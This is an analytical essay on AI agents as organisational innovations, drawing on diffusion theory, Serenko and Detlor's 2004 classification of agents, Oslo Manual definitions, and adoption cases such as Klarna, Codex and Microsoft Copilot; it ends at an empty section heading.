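# Intelligent agents as organisational innovations: adoption, diffusion and effects on work and governance

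## What agents, innovation and diffusion mean

Intelligent agents are computer programs that pursue a task on someone's behalf over several steps and choose their own actions within limits. Software companies have sold them since the 1990s, at first for chores such as filing e-mail and comparing prices. In the past two years, firms have given them much more office work, including answering customers, writing code and drafting documents. Most research on agents concerns how they work. A smaller body of research, in management and information systems, treats them as innovations that people and organisations adopt or reject. This research raises the question of whether a firm that starts using an agent has acquired a piece of software or changed how it divides work and authority, which engineering research does not answer.

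Klarna, a Swedish company that lets online shoppers buy now and pay later, launched a customer-service chatbot that runs on OpenAI's technology in early 2024 (Munis, 2026, *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*). In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the chatbot handled two-thirds of customer chats and did the work of about 700 full-time "agents", which is also the call-centre word for the people who answer customers. Customers could still ask for a person. Those people worked for outside suppliers, not Klarna, and the average number of suppliers' staff Klarna needed fell from 3,000 to a little over 2,000. Klarna expected to save $40 million, the difference between its budget for those suppliers and what it now planned to pay them.

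Klarna adopted a program, a smaller contract with its suppliers, and a new rule about who takes a query first and when a person steps in. In 2025 these parts of the innovation changed separately. Klarna announced a plan to hire human customer-service staff, which headlines presented as proof that the automation had failed. Siemiatkowski replied, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, that the company was giving the software more of the work. Later that year Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported newer figures from him, the work of 853 people and $60 million saved, in an article that also described Klarna as scaling back its plans to replace people. Both accounts can be true, because the program stayed and took on more work while the plan for how many people should work beside it changed. All the figures are Klarna's own, and "the work of 700 people" is an estimate of labour the firm no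 longer needs to buy, not a count of jobs lost.

### Two definitions of an agent

Serenko and Detlor (2004), two researchers at McMaster University's business school in Canada, proposed studying agents as innovations. Their paper, *Intelligent agents as innovations*, described agents as long-lived, autonomous programs that monitor their environment and react to it, and that communicate and collaborate with users and other agents. A long-lived program keeps running after it has answered a command, and an autonomous one works without constant guidance. In their account, an ideal agent would also learn from experience, and could optionally build a profile of its user or move from one machine to another.

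Intelligent agents include user agents, which deal directly with a person, and service agents, which do general work inside a larger system. One user agent, Aria, ran in the background while someone typed an e-mail, picked out keywords near the cursor and offered pictures to attach. Service agents do jobs such as balancing the load on a telephone network, and most people who benefit from them never know they are there.

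Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, study a different kind of tool, Codex, which OpenAI released in April 2025 for programming and which people now also use for documents and data analysis. The researchers are OpenAI employees and two academics whom OpenAI paid as contractors. They contrast conversational tools, where a user asks and the model responds, with agentic tools, where the user delegates a task of many steps to a system that can operate other software, inspect files, run commands, and create or alter documents and code. They class most of this delegated work as production, and a chatbot's answers as closer to consultation. They acknowledge that the line is blurry. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges on Codex used at least one external tool, but so did 21.9% of those on ChatGPT, their example of a conversational product.

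Both definitions include autonomy, meaning that someone sets a goal and the program works out the steps. They differ in how long the program runs and what starts it. A 2004 agent runs continuously and responds to events, while a Codex task starts when the user requests it and ends when it is finished, so a Codex session that closes after an hour is hardly long-lived by the older definition. The definitions also differ in what the program does with its result. Aria offered a picture for the user to attach, and SwiftFile, an assistant inside the e-mail program Lotus Notes, suggested a folder for each message, whereas Codex changes the file directly. By the newer definition, some of the 2004 examples look more like advice than delegation.

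A further difference, which matters more for organisations, is whose task is delegated. Delegating means handing over a task along with some authority to decide how to do it. The typical Codex user delegates their own task, while managers at Klarna delegated work that people at other companies had been doing. The 2026 definition fits the Codex case well but is less useful for Klarna, where one person delegates the task, another used to do it and a third types into the chatbot.

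### Innovation, adoption and assimilation

For the rest of its vocabulary, the field relies on Everett Rogers, a communication researcher whose *Diffusion of Innovations* first came out in 1962. Rogers (1983) defines an innovation as an idea, practice or object that a person or other adopting unit perceives as new. A chatbot can therefore be an innovation for a firm that has never had one, however old the technique. Because practices count too, a new rule for routing queries qualifies even if no new machine comes with it. The definition therefore doesn't settle the Klarna case, because both the program and the arrangement around it are innovations.

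An invention is not the same as an innovation. According to the Open University's *Diffusion of innovations*, part of a course on technology management, how far an invention becomes an innovation depends largely on how it spreads through a population. Rogers requires only that someone perceive an innovation as new. On either view, inventing something and adopting it are separate events, and Rogers put diffusion near the end of a longer process that begins with a problem and runs through research and development.

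Often one firm makes the technology and another uses it, though the division isn't always clear. OpenAI built the model and Klarna built a service on it. Salesforce, which sells business software, both makes and uses its agent, Agentforce. In ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*, the chief executive calls the company "customer zero". Such a firm has learned about agents from using them, but it also has a product to sell, and its results need to be read with that in mind.

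Adoption is the decision to start using an innovation, though Rogers was not quite consistent about this. In his fifth edition, which EBSCO quotes, he refers to "full use of an innovation as the best course of action available", which is much more than a decision. In the 1983 preface, he distinguished the decision to adopt from implementation and complained that researchers had paid more attention to the decision. Rogers's encyclopedia entry, *Diffusion and Adoption of Innovations*, divides the process into five stages: a person or organisation learns of the innovation, forms an attitude to it, decides, puts it to use, and then looks for confirmation that the decision was right.

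At the last stage, adopters may abandon the innovation. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, a review of the theory, El Malouf and Bahemia (2023) distinguish adopters who drop an innovation for a better one from those who drop it because it disappointed them. Headline writers in 2025 put Klarna in the second group. They were wrong about the software, which Klarna never stopped using, but at least partly right about the staffing plan.

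Assimilation is how widely and deeply an organisation uses an innovation after adopting it. El Malouf and Bahemia use the term routinisation for its fullest form, when the adopter has deployed the innovation in full across its activities. A firm where three programmers are trying out a coding agent and a firm where agents handle two-thirds of customer chats have both adopted agents, but they differ in assimilation. A survey with only the question "do you use AI agents?" will not show this difference.

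### Diffusion and the S-shaped curve

Diffusion is the spread of an innovation over time through a population of possible adopters. Rogers defined it as a form of communication with four elements: the innovation, the channels through which people hear of it, time, and the social system they belong to. He thought most people judge a new idea more by what peers who have tried it tell them than by scientific evaluations. An innovation spreads faster if people see it as better than what it replaces, compatible with their values and habits, simple, easy to try on a small scale, and visible in its results.

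The share of adopters, plotted over time, usually forms a stretched S. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms that all eventually adopt agents, the average adoption date is the end of year six, and the dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. Rogers's five categories of adopter would then divide the firms roughly as follows.

| Period | Rogers's category | New adopters | Total so far |
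|---|---|---|---|
| To end of year 2 | Innovators | 25 | 25 |
| Years 3–4 | Early adopters | 135 | 160 |
| Years 5–6 | Early majority | 340 | 500 |
| Years 7–8 | Late majority | 340 | 840 |
| After year 8 | Laggards | 160 | 1,000 |

Imitation is one simple explanation of the shape. If a firm adopts after contact with one that already has, the pace depends on the number of pairs of adopter and non-adopter. With 25 adopters there are 25 × 975 such pairs, about 24,000. With 500 there are 250,000, and with 840 the number falls to about 134,000. Adoption reaches what Rogers calls critical mass somewhere on the way up, and from then on it sustains itself.

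The curve is much easier to interpret afterwards than at the time. In the example, the total grows more than sixfold between the end of year two and the end of year four, then triples, then rises by two-thirds. An observer at the end of year four who knew only about the sixfold growth could not tell whether the ceiling was 1,000 firms or 300, and so could not say which firms were early adopters. Figures on language-model agents go back only to about 2025, so people reading them today face much the same problem.

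The theory has well-known weaknesses, some of which Rogers listed himself. El Malouf and Bahemia report his worry about a pro-innovation bias, the assumption in much diffusion research that everyone should adopt an innovation quickly, without changing or rejecting it. They add that the theory lacks specific variables for collective behaviour, such as the role of standards or of money already sunk in older systems. Clarke (1991), in an outline for information-systems researchers, rated the theory best as description, weaker as explanation and weaker still as prediction. That seems fair, since the S-curve is useful for laying out adoption data but gives little basis for predicting next year's figure.

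### From e-mail assistants to language models

Serenko and Detlor trace the idea of an agent to the computer scientist John McCarthy in the 1950s and credit the name to Oliver Selfridge of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. By the mid-1990s, programs such as Letizia read the web pages a user visited and listed others that might be of interest. Shopping bots soon followed, which searched online stores and compared what they found but did not buy anything. By 2004 many companies also had e-mail systems that read each customer's message and either answered it or forwarded it to an employee, much like Klarna's arrangement twenty years later. The big change since then is that a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce language, can now read the message and make the decisions. It can handle requests that nobody wrote a rule for, and it can act on them once it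 has access to a browser, files or code. One example of a language-model agent is Codex, which at first worked only through a programmer's command line. Another is the personal assistant that Klarna announced for WhatsApp and iMessage in November 2026, which both finds and buys products, according to the full title of the press release, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026).

### What turns on the answer

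An agent can be understood as a technical artefact or as an organisational innovation, meaning a new way of dividing work, assigning authority or arranging relations inside or between organisations. The choice affects what researchers measure. Licences and active users are a sensible measure of how software spreads, but to study a change in the division of work, researchers have to find out which tasks moved, and from whom. Johnston and colleagues lean towards the second view when they argue that, for agentic tools, it matters what work people delegate and whether they begin to organise their workflows around delegation, as well as whether they use the tool at all.

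Salesforce's figures show how much the choice of measure can matter. Fortune (2026) reports that Agentforce handled 3 million support conversations in a little over a year, while the number of support cases fell by 8%, or about 170,000. Benioff has put the cut in support staff at almost half. The number of customers grew over the same period, so the fall in cases probably understates the effect. None of these three figures can be worked out from the other two, and a researcher who had only the number of conversations would know very little about how the work had changed.

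The answer also affects who makes the decision. Rogers's theory distinguishes optional decisions, which each person makes alone, from collective decisions, which a group reaches by consensus, and authority decisions, which a few people with power or expertise make for everyone else. Serenko and Detlor wrote mainly about individual users and expected adoption to depend heavily on how voluntary it felt, though they acknowledged that superiors might order it. A programmer who tries a coding agent for an afternoon is making an optional decision about a tool. Reassigning the work of 700 people, as Klarna did, is an authority decision, and those people were not members of the organisation that made it. Munis reports that Siemiatkowski would stop short of replacing staff who deal directly with large retailers such as Nike, because he thinks they will remain vital for the human connection. That limit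 is a manager's judgement about the business and could not be discovered by studying the software.

How an agent is defined also affects who seems responsible for its mistakes. If it is a product, a wrong answer to a customer looks like a defect, and attention goes to the developer, which built the system. If it is a way of dividing work, attention shifts to the deployer, which put the agent to use, chose which queries it would handle and decided when a person should take over. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna's aim was for the chatbot to make fewer and less severe mistakes, on average, than people do. That is a reasonable target for a service as a whole, but it does not settle who should correct the wrong answers that some customers will still receive.

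## The 2004 analysis of agents as innovations

Serenko and Detlor thought that the shortage of research on why people adopt agents was holding the technology back. They cited the agent researchers Nwana and Ndumu, who had called the field's purely technical approach a major obstacle to the spread of agents among ordinary users. Serenko and Detlor found little or no earlier work that treated agents as innovations, so they sorted agents into three kinds and worked out where agents would fall in three established models from innovation research.

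Their paper makes one testable prediction, that agents built into existing software are the least likely to succeed commercially. Many office workers now encounter agents in this form, inside a word processor or an e-mail program.

### Three kinds of agent

Service agents work in the background of a larger system. Serenko and Detlor divided the other agents, which interact directly with users, by how they reach those users. An embedded agent, such as SwiftFile, the filing assistant in Lotus Notes, is part of a program the user already has. A stand-alone agent is a separate product meant to replace existing programs or ways of doing business. The paper's example is WhenUShop, a free toolbar that appeared next to the browser when someone opened a popular shopping site. It showed them shopping information from elsewhere.

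The border between embedded and stand-alone agents was already a little uncertain. Serenko and Detlor classed web-browsing assistants as embedded because they improve a browser without replacing it, but WhenUShop was also a browser add-on. It seems to count as stand-alone because its makers wanted to change how people shop.

### How new the product is

Kleinschmidt and Cooper (1991) graded 195 new industrial products by how new the technology was and how new the product was to the market and to the firm that made it. About 59 (30.2%) were highly innovative, meaning they were new to the world or opened a new product line. Another 92 (47.2%) were moderately innovative, such as new items in a line the firm already sold. The other 44 (22.6%) were low in innovativeness, meaning they were modifications, cheaper versions, or familiar products that the firm had repositioned.

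When Kleinschmidt and Cooper compared these grades with commercial success, they found a U-shaped relationship, in which the least and most innovative products did better than those in the middle. A possible explanation is that a small revision costs little and reaches customers who already know the product, while a very new product may have no competitors. A product in the middle can cost more than a small revision without being new enough to avoid competition.

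Serenko and Detlor rated service agents as low in innovativeness, embedded agents as moderate and stand-alone agents as high. If the U-shape holds for agents, embedded agents have the worst prospects. Serenko and Detlor also argued that people rarely notice service agents, so they credit any improvement to better software and have nothing to distrust. In their view, people who seek out stand-alone agents tend to be enthusiasts who overlook the risks, while embedded agents reach the general population, many of whom may not trust, like or believe in them.

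The argument about enthusiasts can explain a stand-alone agent's early sales but not its lasting success, because enthusiasts, whom Rogers calls innovators, are only a small fraction of eventual adopters. To sell beyond this group, the agent's maker has to win over the same sceptical public that the maker of an embedded agent faces from launch.

### What the innovation does to competitors

A product's newness does not reveal which firms it threatens. For that, Serenko and Detlor turned to Abernathy and Clark (1985), in *Innovation*, who illustrated their ideas from the history of the American car industry. Abernathy and Clark used the word "transilience" for an innovation's capacity to influence established systems of production and marketing. An innovation can either build on a firm's technical skills and equipment or make them obsolete. Separately, it can either strengthen the firm's ties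 with its customers or create new ones. The combinations give four types:

- **Regular** innovations build on existing skills and serve existing customers, as a faster computer processor does.
- **Niche** innovations use established technology to open a new market. Serenko and Detlor mention fashion clothing and consumer electronics.
- **Revolutionary** innovations make existing skills obsolete but serve the same customers. Word processors did this to typewriters.
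- **Architectural** innovations depart from existing production and also create new links to customers, as the computer mouse and the graphical interface did.

Innovations can move between these types as markets change. In a summary for a course at Delft University of Technology, van der Giesen and Scott (2007) describe the usual path from architectural to regular innovation. As a new industry matures, it refines its product and replaces human skill with machinery. This brings economies of scale but makes the industry rigid. A new technology or a change in demand can sometimes disrupt it again.

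The paper treats service agents as regular innovations. Embedded agents start out as revolutionary because people have to change how they work with a familiar program. They become regular once dealing with an agent seems trivial. Stand-alone agents begin as architectural and may turn into niche or revolutionary innovations as their markets mature.

| Kind of agent | Innovativeness | Commercial prospects | Type at first | Possible later type |
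|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Low | Better | Regular | Regular |
| Embedded | Moderate | Worse | Revolutionary | Regular |
| Stand-alone | High | Better | Architectural | Niche or revolutionary |

Serenko and Detlor's classification of embedded agents is doubtful. Abernathy and Clark's technology axis concerns firms' skills and equipment, but Serenko and Detlor relied on what users notice and have to relearn. SwiftFile may have surprised Lotus Notes users, but it hardly made anyone's knowledge of building e-mail software obsolete. By Abernathy and Clark's criterion, it looks like a regular innovation from the start.

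### How the innovation looks to a user

The remaining model concerns the person who decides whether to use an innovation. Moore and Benbasat (1991), in *Development of an Instrument to Measure the Perceptions of Adopting an Information Technology Innovation*, wanted to improve a field whose results had been mixed and inconclusive, partly because researchers had measured vague concepts badly. They started with Rogers's five characteristics of innovations, added more of their own, had judges sort the draft statements into groups over four rounds, and ran three field tests. The final questionnaire had 38 statements on eight characteristics. People rated each statement on a seven-point scale from "extremely disagree" to "extremely agree". The innovation they rated was a "personal work station", usually a desktop computer with a program such as a word processor or spreadsheet.

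Serenko and Detlor took over all eight characteristics and considered how agents would fare on each.

| Characteristic | What the questionnaire covers | What Serenko and Detlor expected of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Whether it makes my work faster, better or easier | High, because users no longer have to spell out every step |
| Compatibility | Whether it fits the way I work | Mixed: agents do familiar jobs but require new habits |
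| Ease of use | Whether I can learn it and get it to do what I want | Unknown, but more important the more an agent interacts with its user |
| Result demonstrability | Whether I could explain its results to others | Faster adoption where the benefits are easy to show |
| Image | Whether using it raises my standing at work | Helpful in groups that value technology |
| Visibility | Whether I see other people using it | Low for private assistants, higher for agents that deal with other people |
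| Trialability | Whether I could try it properly first | Good, since vendors often offered free trials |
| Voluntariness | Whether I am free not to use it | Important at first, less so over time |

Letizia, the program that read the pages a user visited and suggested others, shows how limited compatibility and visibility can slow an agent's adoption. It ran inside an ordinary browser, but users had to get used to a second window of suggestions they had not asked for. A colleague at the next desk would probably never know it was there.

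Serenko and Detlor advised that users trying out an agent should be able to watch everything it does, adjust it, stop it, and go back to their old way of working at any time. They gave this advice because they considered trust crucial to whether people accept agents. It still applies to agents with far more power.

Serenko and Detlor also wrote that the more an innovation has of these characteristics, the faster people accept it. That is plausible for all eight except voluntariness, since a manager who orders a whole department to use an agent can get complete adoption within a week. Their own remark about orders from superiors is hard to reconcile with the general rule. They also mistakenly define ease of use as how *difficult* people find an innovation. This doesn't affect the argument, but anyone who copied the definition into a survey would get the scale backwards.

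### A coding agent in the three models

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appeared after these models, so it is a reasonable test of how much they can add. A product's position on Kleinschmidt and Cooper's map depends on who sells it. For OpenAI, a company best known for a chatbot, a program that edits a programmer's files was arguably a new product line, and so highly innovative. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and review code, added agents to a coding assistant it already sold. By the same rules those agents are moderately innovative, although they do much the same work and can run on OpenAI's models. Under the U-shape, two similar tools would therefore have quite different chances of success. Yet GitHub's version does not seem to be struggling. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers' spending of credits on its agentic features has more than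 doubled.

Abernathy and Clark allowed for the same invention to have different labels for different firms, and Codex could be any of three types on their map, depending on the firm and the date. A firm that makes traditional programming tools would see Codex as revolutionary, because it serves the same customers and the firm's existing skills may not be enough to match it. For OpenAI, it looks more like a niche innovation, because it takes language models, which the company had already mastered, to a new group of buyers. People now also use Codex for documents and data analysis, so it has reached customers who never bought a programming tool. That makes it architectural for an established toolmaker. If so, Codex has moved from revolutionary to architectural, the reverse of one of the paths that Serenko and Detlor expected for stand-alone agents.

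Moore and Benbasat's questionnaire is more informative here because it shows conflicts within one person's view. A programmer might agree strongly that a coding agent makes them faster but disagree that it "gives me greater control over my work", though both statements measure relative advantage. Ease of use could divide in the same way, because typing a request in plain English takes no training but getting the agent to do what one meant can take several attempts. Compatibility will be low for people who like writing code and don't want to spend the day reviewing it.

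Other characteristics favour the coding agent. A programmer can try it on a copy of a project and throw the result away, though an afternoon with a small project is weak evidence of how it will perform on a large one. Its work is also unusually visible. GitHub's agents submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can see and discuss, so people in a team see the agent's work even if they don't use one themselves. Serenko and Detlor expected this kind of exposure, which Letizia lacked, to speed adoption.

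The questionnaire doesn't produce a forecast, however. That would require weights for the eight characteristics, and Serenko and Detlor acknowledged that nobody could supply these for agents without empirical research.

### Problems with the analysis

The paper reports no data of its own and is best read as a set of hypotheses. Serenko and Detlor classified every kind of agent by argument, without measuring how novel SwiftFile or WhenUShop seemed to users or firms. They acknowledged this in their discussion of user perceptions and recommended that later researchers give Moore and Benbasat's questionnaire to real users.

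They also acknowledged that theorists label the same innovation differently. Kleinschmidt and Cooper would call the electric typewriter a moderate innovation, Abernathy and Clark would call it revolutionary, and Utterback, another innovation theorist, would call it radical. The 2004 analysis cites a review by Garcia and Calantone that found at least 15 concepts of innovativeness in 21 studies. In *More or the same?*, Verhoeven, Kovacs and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,407 articles on radical, disruptive, discontinuous and breakthrough innovation and found that researchers still use the four words inconsistently. A fifth of the 60 highly cited works they examined closely gave no definition.

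Clark used "architectural" in two senses. In 1985 he used it for a departure in both technology and markets. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) applied it to reconfiguring existing product technologies. Codex fits the later sense fairly well, because language models, command lines and programs for editing files all existed before it.

The choice of label matters because it affects a prediction. Embedded agents are "moderate" on one of the paper's maps and "revolutionary" on the other, and only "moderate" implies that they will sell badly. Verhoeven and colleagues think the underlying problem is that researchers treat novelty and impact as the same thing. An invention can be very new and change little, or be a minor modification with large effects. Serenko and Detlor came close to this point when they quoted Abernathy and Clark's remark that regular innovations, though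 nearly invisible, can have dramatic cumulative effects on cost and performance.

The U-shape is the weakest support for the prediction. It comes from research on industrial products, not software, and other researchers have not found it consistently. *Product Innovativeness* (Mayr and Millemann, 2021), a preliminary literature review, lists studies in which innovativeness helped a product, harmed it or made no significant difference, as well as studies that found a curved relationship. Kleinschmidt himself co-wrote one of the studies that found a positive effect. Mayr and Millemann suspect that the effect depends on the kind of newness, since new functions tend to attract buyers and having to learn new behaviour tends to put them off. If they are right, an embedded agent's trouble comes from the relearning, not from its middle position on the scale. A stand-alone agent, which may require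 at least as much relearning, would then have no clear advantage.

### Embedded and stand-alone agents since 2004

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office programs, is a large present-day example of an embedded agent, although some of what it does is closer to answering questions than to carrying out tasks. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*, reports that Copilot had passed 30 million paid seats, or individual licences, by July 2026. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, reports that Microsoft 365 as a whole had 470 million paid seats in October. These figures put Copilot's share at about 6%, and it was probably somewhat higher by the autumn. Microsoft gave no new Copilot seat total in October, but reported that daily users had risen by nearly half in a quarter and more than fivefold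 in a year.

With 30 million paid licences, Copilot has not failed, but most seats at organisations that already paid for Microsoft's office programs still had no Copilot licence. Copilot's satisfaction scores had doubled over the three quarters to July, which suggests that many early users were not very happy with it. That fits Serenko and Detlor's expectation that the general public would be slow to accept an embedded agent and then get used to it. However, the scores are Microsoft's own, and improvements to the product could also explain the rise.

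Stand-alone agents have clearly found buyers, but it is hard to say how many. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a stand-alone coding agent, had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026). By the end of October its sales were running at about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Those figures cover the whole company, including models that other firms put inside their own products. Microsoft offers Anthropic's models to its customers, so some of this revenue comes from embedded agents.

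The optimistic half of the prediction looks right, and the pessimistic half looks wrong as stated, though embedded agents may have taken longer to gain acceptance. This conclusion is tentative because the prediction was about the likelihood of success, and Copilot and Claude are both products that survived. A proper test would compare success rates by kind for all the agents launched in a given year, including the forgotten ones. It would also need a rule for classifying products such as coding agents, which vendors now sell in both forms.

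### Products and users, but not organisations

Copilot's sales figures raise a different difficulty for the 2004 analysis. The number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats grew more than eightfold in the year to autumn 2026. These customers are organisations, and a single purchase covers tens of thousands of people, regardless of how easy each of them thinks the software is to use. From December 2026, Microsoft's Copilot licence for smaller businesses also has a default spending limit of 4,000 credits per user per month, which the supplier who manages the licence can reduce to zero, so how much an employee may delegate to the software depends partly on someone else's budget.

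None of the three models covers decisions like these. Kleinschmidt and Cooper studied products, and Abernathy and Clark studied competition between the firms that make them. Moore and Benbasat come closest because they designed their questionnaire for research inside organisations and included statements about bosses and prestige at work. But each person answers about their own job, and no statement covers which tasks have moved between people, who checks the results, or who has gained or lost authority to decide.

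Suppose two firms, each with 100 programmers, buy the same coding agent. In one, programmers use it when they choose, and nothing else changes. In the other, agents write the first version of every code change, most programmers become reviewers, and new rules set out who may approve the agents' work. The agent is equally innovative in both firms and has the same effect on the vendor's competitors. Programmers in the two firms might answer questions about voluntariness and compatibility differently, but from those answers a researcher could infer only that something had changed in the second firm, not what.

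Serenko and Detlor expected agents to cut the cost of customer support and to create new demands for expertise and security, and they examined such unplanned effects in separate work. They treated these effects as consequences of a product and never considered the reorganised work an innovation in itself. Their paper supports the claim that agents are innovations, but showing that they are *organisational* innovations requires evidence about how firms divide work and authority.

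The 2004 paper gives automatic e-mail systems for customer service as an example. Such a program works in the background of a system the firm already has, so by the paper's criteria it is a service agent, with low innovativeness and little for anyone to notice. It could still be a bigger change for a customer-service department than SwiftFile or WhenUShop, because the program now determines which customers reach a person.

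## When an innovation counts as organisational

Management researchers have several definitions of organisational innovation. They differ mainly on how new the change must be and whether managers must have decided to make it, so an agent that rearranges a department's work may count under some definitions but not others.

### Definitions from management research

The term "organisational innovation" has a wide sense and a narrow one. In the wide sense, it means any innovation that an organisation adopts, so a new drill counts as much as a new rule about who approves overtime. The innovation researcher Fariborz Damanpour gave a similar definition in 1996, quoted in *How Can We Define 'Innovation'?*, when he called innovation "a means of changing an organization". He included new products among these changes. In this wide sense, agents are organisational innovations as soon as a firm installs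 them, so the term gives no information about how work has changed.

The narrow sense owes a lot to Richard Daft's 1978 article *A Dual-Core Model of Organizational Innovation*. Daft separated an organisation's technical core, which does the work the organisation exists to do, from its administrative core, which deals with structure, staffing and control. In the school districts he studied, teachers tended to propose new teaching methods, while administrators tended to propose changes in administration. With agents, a single purchase can lead to both kinds of innovation. Programmers who start using a coding agent have changed the technical core. If their managers then require one approval instead of two before code goes live, because the agent also checks it, they have made an administrative innovation. Different people have to propose this second change, and it may never happen.

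Damanpour and Aravind (2012), in *Managerial Innovation*, say that administrative innovation covers new approaches to strategy, the structure of tasks and units, management processes, and how an organisation motivates and rewards its members. They complain that theories of innovation come mostly from studies of technology in manufacturing, although researchers apply them everywhere. For example, two of the three models in Serenko and Detlor's analysis of agents came from research on industrial products and car making. Damanpour's *Types of innovation* (2020) includes a hybrid type alongside the technical and nontechnical ones, and many office agents probably belong to it.

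Swanson (1994), in *Information Systems Innovation Among Organizations*, divided computer-system innovations into three types. Type I innovations stay within the work of the information-systems department. Type II innovations support the administration of the business, and Type III innovations become part of its core technology, meaning the way it makes its product or delivers its service. *Empirical Evidence on Swanson's Tri-Core Model of Information Systems Innovation* presents this as an extension of the older two-core model. A coding agent is Type I in a bank's computing department but probably Type III in a company that sells software, because writing code is how that company makes its product. Swanson's types show where in a business an agent works, but not whether anyone's authority has changed there, since a Type III agent may leave every decision with the person who made it before.

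*Management innovation* (Birkinshaw, Hamel and Mol, 2008) gives the strictest definition, under which a management practice, process, structure or technique must be "new to the state of the art" and be invented and put into use to further the organisation's goals. Klarna might have met this standard in early 2024, but a retailer that copied its arrangement in 2026 would not, however drastically the change affected that retailer's own customer service. The definition suits a history of management ideas, but anyone studying how an innovation spreads also has to count the organisations that copy it.

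### The Oslo Manual

Statisticians need a definition that managers can apply when filling in a questionnaire. Their standard guide to innovation surveys is the Oslo Manual, which the OECD publishes with Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. Earlier editions covered organisational change only in an annex. The OECD's *Oslo Manual* (2005) made it a separate category of innovation and stopped equating product and process innovation with technological change.

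By the 2005 definition, an organisational innovation is a new organisational method that a firm has put into use in its business practices, workplace organisation or external relations. New methods in workplace organisation include new ways of distributing responsibilities and decisions among employees, which come closest to what an agent might change. Both giving employees more autonomy and centralising decisions can count. New methods in external relations include outsourcing an activity for the first time. The method only has to be new to the firm, so one copied from another firm can count. However, it must result from strategic decisions by management, a condition that Eurostat repeats in its glossary.

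The OECD also said that a merger in itself, a strategy that nobody has carried out, and ceasing to do something, even if the firm performs better as a result, are not organisational innovations. Klarna's reduced use of outside staff would therefore not qualify, but its new rule about which queries the software takes first could.

Organisational innovation was hardest to separate from process innovation. In 2005, the OECD advised that process innovations mainly involve equipment, software and techniques, while organisational innovations mainly involve people and the organisation of work. A firm that changed both could report both. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018* dropped the separate category because research had shown that managers struggled to distinguish the two. It has only two main types, product innovation and business process innovation, and divides the latter by business function.

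Most of the old organisational category now falls under "administration and management", though the 2018 text is inconsistent about the details. One paragraph places workplace organisation under human resource management, but the table comparing the two editions leaves human resource management out of the old organisational category. A customer-service agent would fall under "marketing and sales", because that function now includes customer support. If the agent also changed who is responsible for what, the manager should also report a change in administration, but could easily overlook it.

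Belgium's science policy office (BELSPO) found that merging types of innovation into one business process category could hide changes in the figures. In *CIS 2018*, its report on the first European innovation survey to follow the new manual, the office had expected a break in the figures for process innovation. The combined figure showed no break, and one appeared only when the office separated business process innovation into its component types.

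The 2018 definition also does not require strategic decisions by management. A business process must differ significantly from the firm's previous ones, and the firm must have brought it into use. The OECD concedes that "significantly" is unavoidably subjective, because the same improvement may be trivial for a large technology company and important for a small firm.

### The argument, premise by premise

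The case for calling agents organisational innovations has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An innovation is organisational if adopting it consists in changing who does what and who may decide.
2. Using an agent means delegating tasks and some authority.
3. So adopting agents is an organisational innovation.

The part of premise 1 about who may decide is mostly what distinguishes a reorganisation from a new machine. The "who does what" part alone would count too many changes as organisational, because almost any labour-saving machine changes who does the work it is used for. A restaurant that buys a dishwasher changes who washes the plates, but under the OECD's 2005 guidelines the dishwasher is a process innovation.

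The words "consists in" matter too, because buying a technology can lead to a reorganisation later without being one. *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who select and test automation for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which has a long-term programme to automate work such as operating passenger boarding bridges. The interviewees tended to test the technology on site first and leave questions about workers and processes until later, so they treated adopting a machine and dividing the work around it as separate steps.

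The researchers argue that the steps are less separate than they look, because early choices about suppliers and pilot tests shape the arrangements workers later inherit. Nine interviews at one airport, mostly about physical machinery, can't show how common this is with office software, but they do suggest that a reorganisation can be well under way before anyone has consciously decided on it.

Premise 1 also leaves out some changes that researchers would include. For Damanpour and Aravind, a new bonus scheme is a managerial innovation even if it reassigns no tasks or decisions. This does not weaken the argument, because Premise 1 only has to state a sufficient condition.

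Premise 2 is true almost by definition, since delegation always includes some authority, but that authority can be very slight. Suppose an employee asks an agent to find a hotel for a conference. The agent chooses which sites to search and how to rank the results, the employee picks a hotel, and a manager approves the cost. The agent has made dozens of choices, but nobody's right to decide has changed. If the firm lets the agent book any room under €150 without asking, the agent gains a right to decide that previously belonged to the employee or the manager.

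The argument therefore uses "authority" in two senses. In premise 1 it must mean the right to settle something that matters to the organisation, such as a booking, a refund or a change to its code. In premise 2 it can mean discretion over the steps of a task, which many agents have without the right to settle such matters.

People can use an agent without their organisation adopting one. An employee who delegates part of their job to an agent is still officially responsible for it, so the division of work between colleagues may not have changed. An agent may also do work that nobody did before. For example, a firm might have one read 10,000 old contracts for renewal dates, which no employee ever had time to do. Nobody loses work, but someone now has to deal with the results.

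So the conclusion does not follow as a general claim, but a weaker one does. Adopting an agent is an organisational innovation when the organisation lets the agent decide matters that a particular person used to have to decide, or when it reassigns people's work and authority around the agent. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, gives a reason to prefer this weaker claim. He regards agents as a way of deploying existing kinds of AI, not as a separate technology, and argues that researchers should classify each application, meaning a technology that an organisation uses in a particular business function for a particular purpose. By that approach, one of a firm's agents could be an organisational innovation while another of its agents, running on the same model, is not.

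### Four hard cases

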